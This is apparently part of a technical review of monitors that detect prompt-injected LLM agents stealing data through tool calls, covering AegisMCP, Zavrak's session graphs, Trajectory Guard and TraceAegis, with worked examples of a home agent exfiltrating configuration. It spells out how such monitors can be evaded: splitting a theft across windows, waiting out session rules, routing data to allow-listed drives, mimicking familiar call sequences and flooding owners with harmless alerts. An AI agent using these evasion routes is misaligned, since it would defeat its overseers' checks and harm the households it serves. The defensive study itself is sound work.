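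Zhan and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest analysing short sequences of windows. It would be simpler to keep running totals for every open session, so that the second window's summary would show a chain of four. The hub would then need memory for each open session and a rule for deciding when a session has ended, and an attacker could wait until that rule ended the session before continuing. *Provenance-based Intrusion Detection* describes the same constraint on ordinary computers, where a detector must retain earlier events to discover an intrusion that depends on them.

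*Kairos* (2023), a detector for host computers, links windows that share suspicious nodes and judges them together. This method suits attacks that repeatedly send data to a malicious server, because the server's address appears in several windows. It would probably not reconnect the split theft, because the only node those two windows share is the agent, which appears in every window where it acts. The configuration data passed between the calls through the model's context, and NEBULA has no node for that context.

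### Zavrak's session graph

Zavrak avoids windows by building one graph for the whole session after it ends. The graph can therefore be used to investigate an incident but not to block one. Each call becomes a node, so two calls to the same tool produce two nodes, whereas in NEBULA they produce two edges to one node.

Each node stores the tool's name, the arguments, the response and its length. It also stores a hash of the arguments, reduced to a number below 10,000. Changing the destination of `http_post` would usually change this number, but the number doesn't show whether the new destination is safe. A gateway can collect all of this without access to the agent's reasoning. *TraceAegis* (2025), another detector that analyses agents' tool calls, uses inputs, outputs and call order because they can be collected without that access.

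Order edges connect each call to the next one. A data-flow edge connects an earlier call to a later one if the earlier response is no longer than 1,000 characters and at least one of these conditions holds:

- The first 50 characters of the response appear in the later call's arguments.
- One of the first five words of the response is longer than four characters and appears in those arguments. A "word" here is any run of characters between spaces.

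A session with only one call gets an edge from that node to itself, so that the software always has an edge to process.

When Zavrak lengthened the passage in steps from 50 to 500 characters, the number of edges did not change. The passage condition was redundant on Zavrak's data because the word condition had already found every match it found, but this doesn't establish how many of the edges correspond to real data flows.

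Both kinds of edge are undirected. A session that posts a support request and later reads the configuration would therefore have the same pattern of order edges as one that reads the configuration and later posts it, and only the text on the nodes could distinguish the two.

To work the example by hand, assume that each byte is one character, that `log` returns the 12-character response "entry stored", and that the posted summary mentions an "entryway camera". The graph has four nodes and three order edges:

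`read_config — summarize — log — http_post`

The data-flow rule then gives these results:

| Pair of calls | Did data flow? | Does the rule add an edge? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_config`, `summarize` | Yes | No | The response has 4,812 characters |
| `summarize`, `http_post` | Yes | No | The response has 1,090 characters |
| `log`, `http_post` | No | Yes | "entry" is part of "entryway" |

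The remaining pairs get no edge either, because the rule skips the long responses from `read_config` and `summarize`. It therefore misses both steps that carried the configuration out of the house and adds one flow that never happened. This result depends on the sizes and wording invented for this example. If the summary had 900 characters and the agent posted it unchanged, the rule would correctly connect `summarize` to `http_post`. But configuration files longer than 1,000 characters are not unusual.

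### Flows that text matching misses or invents

The rule can also miss a flow for reasons other than length. It tests only the start of a response, so it fails if a password comes after the opening words and the agent copies only the password. It also fails if the model translates or rewrites the text.

Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, give an example of deliberate rewriting. A web page contains a confidential patient note and a hidden instruction to include the note in a research memo in polished language. The agent's memo reveals the diagnosis and treatment without quoting the page. In another of their cases, the agent saves a financial forecast to memory in one session and puts it in a report days later. A graph that covers a single session can't contain that flow.

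Text can also influence an agent that copies none of it, as when an email leads the agent to choose a different tool. The paper's main example of this involves more copying than its description suggests. A poisoned search result contains an instruction to submit the agent's findings to a web address, and the agent then calls a tool with that address. A search of the full text would find the match, but Zavrak's rule would miss it in the version the paper prints because the address comes after the first five words.

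False edges arise from common words, such as "entry", and from data formats. If a response and a later call's arguments both begin with `{"path":`, the rule may connect them even if the paths differ. The rule can also draw an edge from the wrong source. If the owner asks about the kitchen, a tool's response may begin with "Kitchen" and a later call may use the same word. The rule may then connect the response to the call, although the agent took the word from the owner's request.

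Cai and colleagues combine several other ways of matching text in their own auditor, NeuroTaint:

- It adds a unique marker to untrusted text and searches for the marker in later calls. An exact match is strong evidence, but a model that rewrites the text may drop the marker, and the monitor has to alter what the agent reads.
- It measures the longest sequence of characters that two texts share in the same order, as a fraction of the shorter text. This can find a copied address in the middle of a response.
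- It converts both texts to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and compares them. This can catch a paraphrase. For long documents, it compares one passage at a time so that a short planted instruction doesn't get lost.

Embeddings would be easy to try in Zavrak's system, which already computes them for its nodes with the same model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. But they might add false edges, since most texts in a session about a camera will have similar meanings. On 400 test scenarios, NeuroTaint as a whole had 92.1% precision and 93.5% recall. These figures don't apply to a small live monitor, because the team wrote the scenarios around the kinds of flow that NeuroTaint handles, and the system works offline and sometimes queries a language model.

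A monitor could avoid missing flows within a session by assuming that every call used every earlier response. *Sightline* (2026), a study of data flow through model calls, notes that this kind of assumption also marks data that the output never used. For *n* calls, the assumption produces *n*(*n* − 1)/2 edges, which is six for both the theft and the legitimate backup. Zhao points out that a graph built this way shows nothing about the session except its length.

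### Which facts each encoding keeps

| Fact | NEBULA window | Zavrak's session graph |
|---|---|---|
| Order of calls | In the timestamps | As neighbours, without direction |
| Time between calls | Kept | Lost |
| Text of arguments and responses | Lost | Kept |
| Data passed between calls | Lost | Partly kept, with errors |
| Destination of sent data | A node of its own | Within the text of the arguments |
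| Server that supplied the tool | Kept as an attribute | Lost |
| Connection to other sessions | Through shared nodes | Lost |
| When the graph is ready | After each window | After the session |

For the theft, NEBULA records the new address and the five-second burst of calls, while Zavrak's graph stores the text of the configuration and the summary. Neither has a record of the web page that started the attack unless the agent fetched it with a tool call in the same session. In that case, NEBULA would record only another call and perhaps a connection, while Zavrak's graph would store the page's text, including the planted instruction. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), covered in a later section, goes further by tracing each argument to the tool or user prompt that supplied it.

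Building Zavrak's graph requires reading the text to find data-flow edges, so it poses the same privacy risk as a monitor that reads text, even if the graph's nodes hold only metadata.

It is unclear how much accurate data-flow edges improve detection. Few datasets allow a direct check, because someone has to label the true flows by hand. *AgentTrails* (2026), which describes a tool for analysing agents' logs, reports ten labelled traces with 234 dependence edges as a first step. Zhao tested the value of the edges indirectly, by using them to predict whether agents would fail at ordinary tasks. In six collections of runs, Zhao compared dependence edges recovered from the traces with altered edges that kept the number of earlier steps each step relied on but changed which steps they were. The recovered edges predicted failure no better than the altered ones, with an average AUROC difference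 of −0.0003 and no reliable difference in any collection after correction for multiple tests. In three of the six collections, simply linking each step to the one before it gave better predictions than the recovered edges.

Zhao's experiment might have missed a real benefit, because it studied failures rather than attacks and two of its four graph measures could not change when the edges moved. It still gives reason for caution about chain length and similar summaries, which tend to grow with the number of calls. Checking every camera in the house, for example, is harmless but would produce a longer chain than the four-call theft. A fair test of a graph-based monitor should therefore include a baseline that only counts the calls in each session.

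## Scoring a graph as events arrive

After building a ten-second graph, AegisMCP gives each new edge five scores, adds them with different weights and compares the total with two thresholds. A small neural network calculates one score from the shape of the graph. The others depend on the session summary, how recently a similar event occurred, details such as destination and size, and how many connections surround the edge.

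### The graph network

The network is a version of GraphSAGE, which *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec, 2017) introduced for graphs that keep gaining nodes. Most earlier methods learned a separate vector (a list of numbers) for each node, so they had no vector for a node absent from training. GraphSAGE learns a rule for calculating a node's vector from its own properties and those of its neighbours, and can apply that rule to a new tool or address as soon as one appears.

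The calculation runs in rounds. In each round, every node averages its neighbours' vectors and combines the result with its own. PyTorch Geometric's *torch_geometric.nn.conv.SAGEConv*, the documentation for the software layer that AegisMCP uses, gives this formula:

x′ᵢ = W₁xᵢ + W₂ · mean(xⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the node's current vector, the mean covers its neighbours *j*, and W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights. The original method also passes the result through a non-linear function and rescales it to length 1. AegisMCP runs three rounds, so a node's vector can depend on nodes up to three edges away. This covers the whole graph of the theft, where `read_config` is three edges from the outside address.

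At the start, a node's vector depends only on its type. Suppose that each vector has two numbers, with (1, 0) for an agent, (0, 1) for a tool and (1, 1) for a remote address. Suppose also that W₁ leaves a vector unchanged, W₂ halves it, and information passes both ways along an edge. One round then gives:

| Node | Own vector | Average of neighbours | New vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0.5) |
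| `read_config`, `summarize`, `log` | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 1) |
| `http_post` | (0, 1) | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 1.25) |
| 203.0.113.9 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1.5) |

`http_post` now has a different vector from the other tools because one of its neighbours is an outside address. Zhan and colleagues don't specify whether information passes both ways. If it passed only from source to target, all four tools would still have the same vector.

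To score an edge, the detector joins the vectors of its two ends and feeds them to another small network. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), then converts the network's output z to a score between 0 and 1. For the edge from `http_post` to the address, the joined vector is (0.5, 1.25, 1, 1.5). If the network were a single weighted sum with invented weights of 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 and a constant of −2, z would be 0.4 and the edge score about 0.60.

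### What the network can't distinguish

The legitimate backup would get the same edge score. Its graph has the same shape, and the owner's server starts with the same vector as the attacker's because both are remote addresses. AegisMCP also makes a small learned adjustment for each edge type, but both sessions have the same edge types. Only the other four scores can distinguish the two sessions.

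Averaging also discards counts. In the example, the agent's new vector would be (1, 0.5) whether it had called four tools or forty. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) proves that, in general, a mean preserves the proportions of different neighbours but not their number. If every node starts with the same vector, averaging captures no structure.

According to the same paper, averaging can still work well when nodes have rich properties that rarely repeat, such as the text of articles in a citation network. AegisMCP is nearly the opposite case because the three kinds of event it collects involve only four types of node. Summing the neighbours' vectors would preserve the counts, and the library lets developers change the aggregation rule. AegisMCP instead counts nearby connections in a separate score.

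### Two versions of the novelty rule

The novelty score is 1 if the monitor hasn't recorded a matching event for longer than a set time Δ, and 0 otherwise:

s = 1[t − last seen > Δ]

Here t is the current time, and 1[…] equals 1 when the bracketed condition is true. Because of the time limit, a connection that the home last made a year ago can count as new again.

Zhan and colleagues define a match in two ways. In the text of the paper, two events match if they have the same type of source, edge and target. In the scoring algorithm, the source and target must be the same individual nodes. The choice matters a great deal, as these cases with Δ set to one day illustrate:

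| Event | Novelty by type | Novelty by node |
|---|---|---|
| `http_post` contacts 203.0.113.9 for the first time, an hour after a weather tool contacted its usual service | 0 | 1 |
| `http_post` contacts the owner's backup server, an hour after the last backup | 0 | 0 |
| The agent installs its first new server in months | 1 | 1 |

Matching by type is nearly useless against exfiltration, because any recent outgoing connection makes every other destination count as familiar. Matching by node detects exfiltration, but it also gives a score of 1 to the owner's first backup to a new server. The paper reports that the novelty score improves recall on new domains and ports, which fits matching by node better.

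The algorithm saves computing time by scoring only edges that aren't already in its memory. As the algorithm is printed, this makes the node version of the novelty score redundant. An edge with no history has no last-seen time, so every edge that reaches the scoring step would score 1 unless the two memories expire at different times.

The filter also removes most of the graph. If the agent has used all four tools before, the only edge of the theft left to score is the one from `http_post` to 203.0.113.9. The graph network receives only the new edges, so its input would be a graph of two nodes. Every first connection from a known tool to a new address would then have the same edge score.

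A theft through a shared drive that the household already uses might get no score. A repeated theft might also go unscored, because the algorithm adds new edges to memory even if they raised an alert. The filter would also skip repeated calls to a malicious server until the memory expired. Zhan and colleagues call that memory short-lived but don't say how long it lasts. Their software may not follow the printed algorithm exactly, so anyone rebuilding the detector should check how the software treats repeated edges.

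### Adding the scores and setting the alert level

The detector combines the five scores in a weighted sum:

total = w₁·edge + w₂·session + w₃·novelty + w₄·attributes + w₅·local

The session score combines measures from the session summary, such as chain length. The attribute score uses the byte count, port, destination, call status and any change in the call's scope. The local score depends on how many connections the two nodes have. Zhan and colleagues chose the weights that gave the best average precision (AP) on a validation set, a separate part of the data used for tuning, while limiting false alarms per hour. They don't report the weights, so the numbers below are illustrative.

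| Score | Weight | Theft to a new address | First backup to the owner's new server | Theft to a familiar shared drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Session | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Novelty, by node | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Attributes | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Local | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Total** | | **0.735** | **0.735** | **0.415** |

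The theft to a new address and the first backup get the same score. If the owner put the backup server on the allow-list, the backup's attribute score might fall to 0.20 and its total to 0.615. The theft to the shared drive scores lowest, assuming it passes the filter and gets scored at all.

AegisMCP has two alert levels, "observe" and "high". Suppose "observe" starts at 0.5 and "high" at 0.7. The theft to a new address then raises a high alert. If novelty were scored by type, the theft's total could drop to 0.535, enough only for "observe". A window boundary in the middle of the theft could also reduce the alert to "observe". If the shorter chain lowered the session score from 0.70 to 0.45, the total would be about 0.67.

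The thresholds use hysteresis, so an alert level starts at one total and ends at a lower one. If "high" starts at 0.7 and ends below 0.65, totals of 0.735, 0.68 and 0.62 in successive windows produce "high", "high" and "observe". Without hysteresis, the second window would drop to "observe", and the owner could receive a stream of changing alerts if the total hovered around 0.7.

Fixed rules can also raise the alert level, for example when an install is followed by traffic to a new domain or when a door unlocks at night. These rules matter most for attacks that produce ordinary graphs. The unlock rule doesn't require the network to learn what a dangerous unlock looks like, although it would presumably also flag an owner who comes home late.

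### Training the detector

Zhan and colleagues train the graph network in two stages because labelled attacks are scarce. In the first stage, which uses only benign windows, they hide some edges and train the network to tell them from invented ones. They take session and time into account when choosing the invented edges, presumably so that the network can't reject a pair of nodes just because the two were never active together.

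They don't give the formula for this stage, but Hamilton and colleagues use a related one for training without labels. For a node *u*, a nearby node *v* and random nodes *n*, it is

J = −log σ(zᵤ·zᵥ) − Q · E[log σ(−zᵤ·zₙ)]

where z is a node's final vector, the dot product zᵤ·zᵥ measures how similar two vectors are, Q is the number of random nodes, and E is an average over them. Training tries to make J small by moving neighbours' vectors together and unrelated ones apart. With one random node, dot products of 2 for the neighbours and −1 for the unrelated pair give a J of 0.44. Reversing the signs raises it to 3.44.

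If nodes start only with their types, pretraining can teach the network that tools often contact remote addresses, but not which addresses a particular household uses. The paper describes pretraining as a way to learn what is normal in each home, but most knowledge of normal destinations would have to come from the novelty memory and the allow-list.

In the second stage, a small classifier learns from labelled attacks and similar benign sessions. Its output is then calibrated, for example with Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve that converts raw scores into probabilities. Calibration depends on the proportion of attacks in the data used to fit it. If one session in ten is an attack, an output of 0.8 will overstate the risk in a home where attacks are rare.

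The labelled attacks come from the same families as the test attacks, so the headline results measure an easier task than detecting zero-day (previously unknown) threats. The paper's conclusion nevertheless presents AegisMCP as a way to detect such threats. A better test would train the classifier only on chained exfiltration and check whether it detects a malicious server.

### The testbed and results

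The mini-PC that ran Home Assistant and the detector had a four-core Intel N150 processor and 16 GB of memory. Nineteen of the twenty devices were simulated, including two door locks, and the other was a real camera with a siren.

Zhan and colleagues generated 24 to 48 hours of household activity, with tens of thousands of sessions, and injected attacks into 10% of them by default. They divided the sessions into training, validation and test sets. They chose a threshold for each detector that kept the false-positive rate (FPR) at or below 2% on the validation set, then applied it to the test set.

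They compared AegisMCP with four other methods:

- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, used only features of network traffic.
- A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a neural network for sequences, processed tool names and coarse details in order.
- A graph convolutional network (GCN) treated all edges as the same kind.
- A relational GCN (R-GCN) learned separate weights for each type of edge.

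| Detector | AUROC | AP | Recall at the 2% FPR cap | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AegisMCP | 0.985 | 0.947 | 55.7% | 0.072 |
| Traffic XGBoost | 0.975 | 0.913 | 12.7% | 0.000 |
| GRU | 0.944 | 0.874 | 22.8% | 0.036 |
| R-GCN | 0.828 | 0.723 | 32.9% | 0.000 |
| GCN | 0.735 | 0.509 | 0.0% | 0.000 |

AegisMCP has the best value in every column except false alarms. Its AUROC is only 0.010 higher than XGBoost's, but at the chosen thresholds it detects more than four times as many attacks. It still misses 44% of attacks at its threshold.

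The recalls were not measured at equal false-alarm rates. XGBoost and R-GCN raised no false alarms on the test set, so looser thresholds might have let them catch more attacks while still raising no more false alarms than AegisMCP. This makes the large gap in recall less reliable, but it doesn't explain AegisMCP's better AUROC and AP, which don't depend on a single threshold.

The test set may also have been small. The four non-zero recalls match 44, 10, 18 and 26 detections out of 79 attacked sessions, and no smaller number of attacked sessions would produce all four. If 79 is correct, the 95% confidence interval for AegisMCP's recall runs from about 45% to 66%. Zhan and colleagues mention calculating confidence intervals but don't include any in the results table.

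It is also unclear which version of AegisMCP the table describes. AegisMCP includes a second detector, Lite-F, a random forest in which many decision trees vote using 19 hand-designed features. According to the text, Lite-F is competitive in AP and has higher recall at a low FPR. The table has no separate row for Lite-F, and the AegisMCP row is named "Lite GraphSage", with `score_lite` as its score column. If the random forest does catch more attacks, the graph network may not be worth its extra complexity on this task. A later section compares their speed and power use.

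### Why the other graph networks did badly

Zhan and colleagues offer an explanation for each weak graph baseline. A plain GCN ignores types and blends neighbouring nodes, which blurs short, rare patterns such as an install followed by a call and an outgoing connection. R-GCN keeps the types but must learn many weights from small graphs and few labels, so it fits the training data too closely. They add that, within ten seconds, the session summary and novelty score contain most of the useful information about time, so passing information through several graph layers adds little.

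The first explanation fits the design of GraphSAGE. A GCN averages a node's vector with its neighbours' vectors, while GraphSAGE gives each of the two its own weights. Hamilton and colleagues found that this separation improved accuracy considerably on citation, Reddit and protein data.

But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the type of graph network. AegisMCP also uses session features and a novelty score, and it is the only model the paper lists as pretrained. Removing pretraining lowered AegisMCP's AP by more than 20 percentage points, to below 0.747, which is close to R-GCN's 0.723. Much of the gap between the two may therefore come from pretraining rather than GraphSAGE. The caption of another chart also describes the GCN and R-GCN as intentionally weak references.

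The paper gives less detail on the other ablations, which remove a component and retrain the detector. Removing session features lowers precision, especially on chained exfiltration. Removing novelty lowers recall on first contacts with providers and domains, although the attribute score partly makes up for it. The paper does not give the size of either effect.

None of these ablations removes the graph network and keeps everything else, which would be the most useful test. Lite-F is the closest substitute because it uses hand-designed features and no graph network. Its reported performance suggests that a few facts about the session may provide most of the signal, such as its length, any recent install and whether the destination is new. That would also explain why XGBoost ranks sessions almost as well from traffic alone.

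AegisMCP can also add a score from a text filter, which a later section covers.

### Labels that resemble the detector's features

Zhan and colleagues labelled the sessions with rules and checked some of the labels by hand. One rule matches an install followed by a call to the new provider, and another matches an unusual destination after sensitive access. The detector has features for closeness to an install, new destinations and rare paths, so it can score well partly by learning the labelling rules.

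The rules can also hide the detector's mistakes. If they label a theft to a familiar shared drive as benign, or the owner's first backup to a new server as an attack, the detector counts as correct when it makes the same mistake. Either error would make the measured accuracy higher than the detector's accuracy in a home.

AegisMCP doesn't simply copy the rules, since its recall would then presumably be much higher than 55.7%. A comparison with a rules-only filter would help show how much the learned model adds. The paper's ablation chart includes such a filter, but the paper gives no accuracy figures for it.

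Scripts and attack templates generated the activity in the dataset, without language models, according to the paper. Random delays and filler calls add some variety, but a real agent may retry a failed call, choose an odd tool or read the same file twice. Benign sessions like these would probably cause more false alarms than scripted routines do. The data was split by session, so sessions from one template can appear in both training and test sets. A later section examines how much such splits can inflate accuracy.

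These weaknesses are common in security research. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), Arp and colleagues describe ten pitfalls and find them widespread, even in papers at leading conferences. The review *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) lists problems including inaccurate labels, unsuitable baselines and lab-only evaluation, all of which are concerns here. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are heuristic and that real homes are more varied than their testbed.

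### How many false alarms a home would get

The reported 0.072 false alarms per hour is about 1.7 a day, which many owners might accept, but that rate is hard to reconcile with a 2% false positive rate. If the testbed produced 20,000 sessions in 48 hours and 90% were benign, a 2% false positive rate would mean 360 false alarms, or 7.5 an hour, roughly a hundred times the reported rate.

Part of the explanation is that 2% was the FPR limit on the validation set, not the rate measured on the test set. The reported AP of 0.947 also suggests a lower test rate. If the test set had the default 10% share of attacks, 55.7% recall and an FPR of exactly 2% would limit AP to about 0.915, even if every detected attack ranked above every false alarm and every missed attack ranked immediately below the false alarms. Under the same assumption, an AP of 0.947 requires an FPR of no more than about 1.2%.

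The hourly figures suggest an even lower rate. The GRU's 0.036 is exactly half of AegisMCP's 0.072, which would fit one false alarm for the GRU and two for AegisMCP over about 28 hours. If the test set had 79 attacked sessions and 711 benign ones, two false alarms would be an FPR of about 0.3%. With so few false alarms, an FPR of 1% would still be plausible.

A small test set could also make the hourly false-alarm rate misleading. If false alarms were counted only in the test sessions but divided by the whole household's running time, a monitor that checked every session would produce more false alarms per hour than reported.

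In the earlier example with invented counts, precision fell sharply when attacks became rare. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, used Bayes' theorem to calculate this effect. If *p* is the share of sessions with an attack, *R* is recall and *F* is the false-positive rate, then

precision = pR / [pR + (1 − p)F]

For AegisMCP's recall of 55.7%, the formula gives:

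| Share of sessions attacked | Real alerts at 2% FPR | Real alerts at 0.3% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 76% | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 22% | 65% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 16% |

The test used the first row's share of attacks, but the share in a real home is probably closer to the third row's or lower. If one session in 1,000 is attacked, the FPR would have to fall to about one in 1,800 benign sessions, with no loss of recall, for half of the alerts to be real.

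Axelsson reached a similar conclusion for a small office network that recorded a million events a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a monitor that detected every intrusive event would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering its detection rate to 70% would reduce that share only to 58%. When attacks are rare, cutting false alarms improves precision much more than raising recall does.

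For a home with 50 agent sessions a day, a 2% FPR means about one false alarm a day. If one session in 1,000 contained an attack, the owner would get a real alert about once every 36 days, with about 36 false alarms in between. At a 0.3% FPR, there would be about five false alarms for each real one, which is more manageable if each alert is easy to check. AegisMCP's alerts list the edges, session features and new destinations that contributed most to the score, so an owner might at least recognise the address of a new backup server.

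Zhan and colleagues suggest reducing false alarms by adding repeated harmless paths to an allow-list, setting maintenance periods and adjusting how long the novelty memory lasts. These changes need no retraining, but an attacker could exploit each one. An allow-listed cloud drive, for example, could become the easiest destination for stolen data.

False alarms can also help an attacker directly. Axelsson mentions the old advice to defeat a building's alarm system during the day, when the staff are used to false alarms. In a home, planted text could make an agent contact several harmless new addresses, so that the owner learns to dismiss that kind of alert before the theft.

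## Sequence models and profiles of normal behaviour

A monitor can use the order of an agent's tool calls without a graph network. It records the sequences that occur in normal sessions and flags later ones that don't fit. *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) introduced this method for ordinary programs, using system calls rather than tool calls.

### Short runs of system calls

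The method slides a window along a log of a program's system calls and records which calls follow which, and at what distance, in a table of normal pairs. When the program runs again, each pair that isn't in the table counts as a mismatch. The method doesn't use the timing or arguments of the calls.

Forrest and colleagues sent 112 test messages through sendmail, a mail program, and recorded more than 1.5 million system calls, but the table for a window of six calls had only about 1,500 entries. Checking a new record takes a few lookups per call. Their 1996 software processed about 1,250 system calls a second, while an agent might make one tool call every few seconds.

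With the same window, successful attacks on sendmail produced mismatches in 0.3% to 4.2% of pairs. Harmless programs such as `ls`, which lists files, differed more from sendmail's table, with mismatches in 5% to 32% of pairs.

That didn't matter in 1996, because each program had its own table. Forrest and colleagues expected a program's behaviour to be stable because its code is fixed and makes system calls at fixed places. An LLM agent has no such fixed path, and one request from its owner may differ from the next as much as `ls` differs from `sendmail`.

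### The same method with tool names

Suppose a new monitor has recorded three benign sessions:

| Owner's request | Tool calls |
|---|---|
| Find out why the camera drops offline | `read_config → summarize → log` |
| Put today's calendar on the kitchen display | `read_calendar → summarize → http_post` |
| Send the temperature to the energy service | `read_sensor → log → http_post` |

If the monitor looks up to three calls ahead, each session adds three pairs to the table. It then checks the theft, `read_config → summarize → log → http_post`:

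| Pair | Distance | In the table? |
|---|---|---|
| `read_config`, `summarize` | 1 | Yes |
| `summarize`, `log` | 1 | Yes |
| `log`, `http_post` | 1 | Yes |
| `read_config`, `log` | 2 | Yes |
| `summarize`, `http_post` | 2 | No, only at distance 1 |
| `read_config`, `http_post` | 3 | No |

For a session of *L* calls and a look-ahead of *k*, where *L* is at least *k*, the number of pairs is

k × (L − (k + 1)/2)

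which is 3 × (4 − 2) = 6 here. Two of the six are new, so the mismatch rate is 33%. A monitor that compared only neighbouring calls would find nothing unusual.

The owner's first backup makes the same four calls and also scores 33%. A harmless new request can score higher still. If the owner asks who is at the door and the agent calls `take_snapshot → describe_image → send_message`, all three pairs are new and the rate is 100%. Any threshold low enough to catch the theft would also flag this session.

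Adding the backup to the table stops that false alarm, but the theft then scores zero. An attacker could also steal the calendar with `read_calendar → summarize → http_post`, which scores zero from the start because the table doesn't include destinations. Forrest and colleagues acknowledged that their method also misses intrusions that use only normal sequences of calls.

### Trajectory Guard

A table of pairs doesn't include the owner's request. Trajectory Guard, a neural network that Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, describes, compares the request with the agent's steps. It has two parts:

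- A task encoder takes an embedding of the request and reduces it from 384 numbers to 128.
- An autoencoder reads the steps. Its first half, a GRU like the one in AegisMCP's baseline, reads an embedding of each step in order and compresses the sequence into 128 numbers. Its second half tries to rebuild the steps from those numbers.

Training uses only good sessions and minimises

loss = contrastive loss + 0.5 × reconstruction loss

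The contrastive loss moves a request's vector closer to the vector of its own steps and away from the vectors of steps from other sessions. Its usual form is max(0, d₁ − d₂ + 1), where d₁ is the distance to the right steps and d₂ the distance to the wrong ones. With distances of 0.4 and 1.1, it equals 0.3. If the reconstruction loss is 0.2, the sum of the two losses is 0.5. The contrastive loss trains the network to recognise whether the steps suit the task, while the network learns which sequences of steps are coherent from the reconstruction loss.

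In principle, this could distinguish the theft from the backup. Posting the configuration suits a request to back it up, but not a question about a camera. But the monitor needs the request, and a cloud agent doesn't normally send it to the hub.

Advani trained the network on 5,752 good sessions from two public collections, Galileo and AgentAlign. He made abnormal sessions for the test by having GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into good ones. Most of these steps are mistakes rather than attacks. In one example, an agent looking up new music also closes the music app.

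The paper reports results as F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Trajectory Guard scored 0.88 on Galileo and 0.94 on AgentAlign. Older methods that average the steps into one vector reached at most 0.69, since one odd step has little effect on an average. Gemini Flash 1.5, used as a judge, scored 0.95 on the two collections together, compared with 0.92 for Trajectory Guard. However, it was much slower than Trajectory Guard, which took 32 milliseconds on a server graphics processor.

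These scores depend on a test in which 836 of 1,836 sessions were abnormal. The precision of 0.94 and recall of 0.91 imply about 50 false alarms among the 1,000 normal sessions, a false-positive rate of about 5%. Tests in this field often contain a high share of attacks. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. One of their own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, but at a 2% attack rate it raised about 12 false alerts for every true one.

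The best evidence that Trajectory Guard detects attacks comes from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark for agents. The network flagged 86% of the benchmark's 3,802 attacked sessions, none of which were used in training. But the test included no benign RAS-Eval sessions, so the FPR is unknown, and a monitor that flagged every session would have scored 100%. The network might also have been reacting to RAS-Eval's unfamiliar tasks and format as well as to the attacks.

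Both parts of the loss improve F1. On a balanced validation set, F1 was 0.92 with both, 0.82 with the contrastive part alone and 0.75 with the reconstruction part alone. F1 falls as sessions get longer, from 0.96 for two to five steps to 0.87 for eleven or more. Advani attributes this to the fixed 128 numbers, which can't hold every detail of a long sequence. The network then rebuilds long valid sessions poorly and raises more false alarms.

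Trajectory Guard is a neural network that learns its patterns from data, and Abbasi and colleagues correctly list it as a recurrent autoencoder. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026), which describes the session graphs covered earlier, wrongly classes it as a set of rules that can't generalise beyond predefined patterns.

### TraceAegis

*TraceAegis* learns readable rules from normal sessions. Its main example is a clinic agent that looks up symptom keywords, asks a tool which departments suit the patient and fetches a checklist from each department. The system works in four steps:

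1. It gives each tool a level based on its position in past sessions. Tools that the agent uses in either order, such as the orthopaedics and psychiatry checklists, share a level.
2. It splits each session into short units. A visit to both departments becomes one unit that ends in orthopaedics and another that ends in psychiatry.
3. A language model writes a rule for each unit and merges similar ones, for example "knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics".
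4. For a new session, the system first checks whether each unit has occurred before. If so, a language model checks whether the conditions in the rule still hold.

Splitting sessions into units avoids some false alarms, because familiar units in a new order don't trigger an alert. But splitting can also make the theft look familiar. If the home's normal sessions include `read_config → summarize → log` and a regular backup, `read_config → summarize → http_post`, the theft splits into these two units and passes the structural check.

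Detection then depends on comparing the destination with the rule. Under the published prompt for this comparison, two sets of conditions match if at least one pair of items has a similar meaning, even if other items are extra or missing. If the backup rule listed both "configuration summary" and "backup server", a post to the attacker's server might match on the first item alone.

The evaluation covered the clinic agent and a second agent that files purchase requests, with 1,300 benign sessions and 300 abnormal ones collected for each. The table compares a language model's F1 when it judged the sessions directly with its F1 when it worked within TraceAegis.

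| Language model | Clinic, model alone | Clinic, TraceAegis | Purchasing, model alone | Purchasing, TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.666 | 0.814 | 0.512 | 0.739 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.670 | 0.897 | 0.543 | 0.922 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.843 | 0.942 | 0.846 | 0.906 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.865 | 0.948 | 0.648 | 0.936 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.850 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.932 |

TraceAegis improved every model. Among the models whose names give their size, the smallest has 27 billion parameters, too many for most home hubs. For the last two models, the reported precision and recall imply false-positive rates of roughly 3% to 8%. The tool levels contributed more than the rules. With GPT-OSS-120B on the clinic task, removing the levels cut F1 from 0.948 to 0.499, while removing the rules cut it to 0.892.

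Half of the abnormal sessions had an unfamiliar sequence of calls, caused by an improper request or a malicious tool response. The other half had a familiar sequence but a wrong result, such as a referral to psychiatry for back pain. With GPT-OSS-120B on the purchasing task, TraceAegis caught all 150 sessions with an unfamiliar sequence and 130 of those with a wrong result. Many of the wrong results could just as easily come from a faulty tool as from an attacker.

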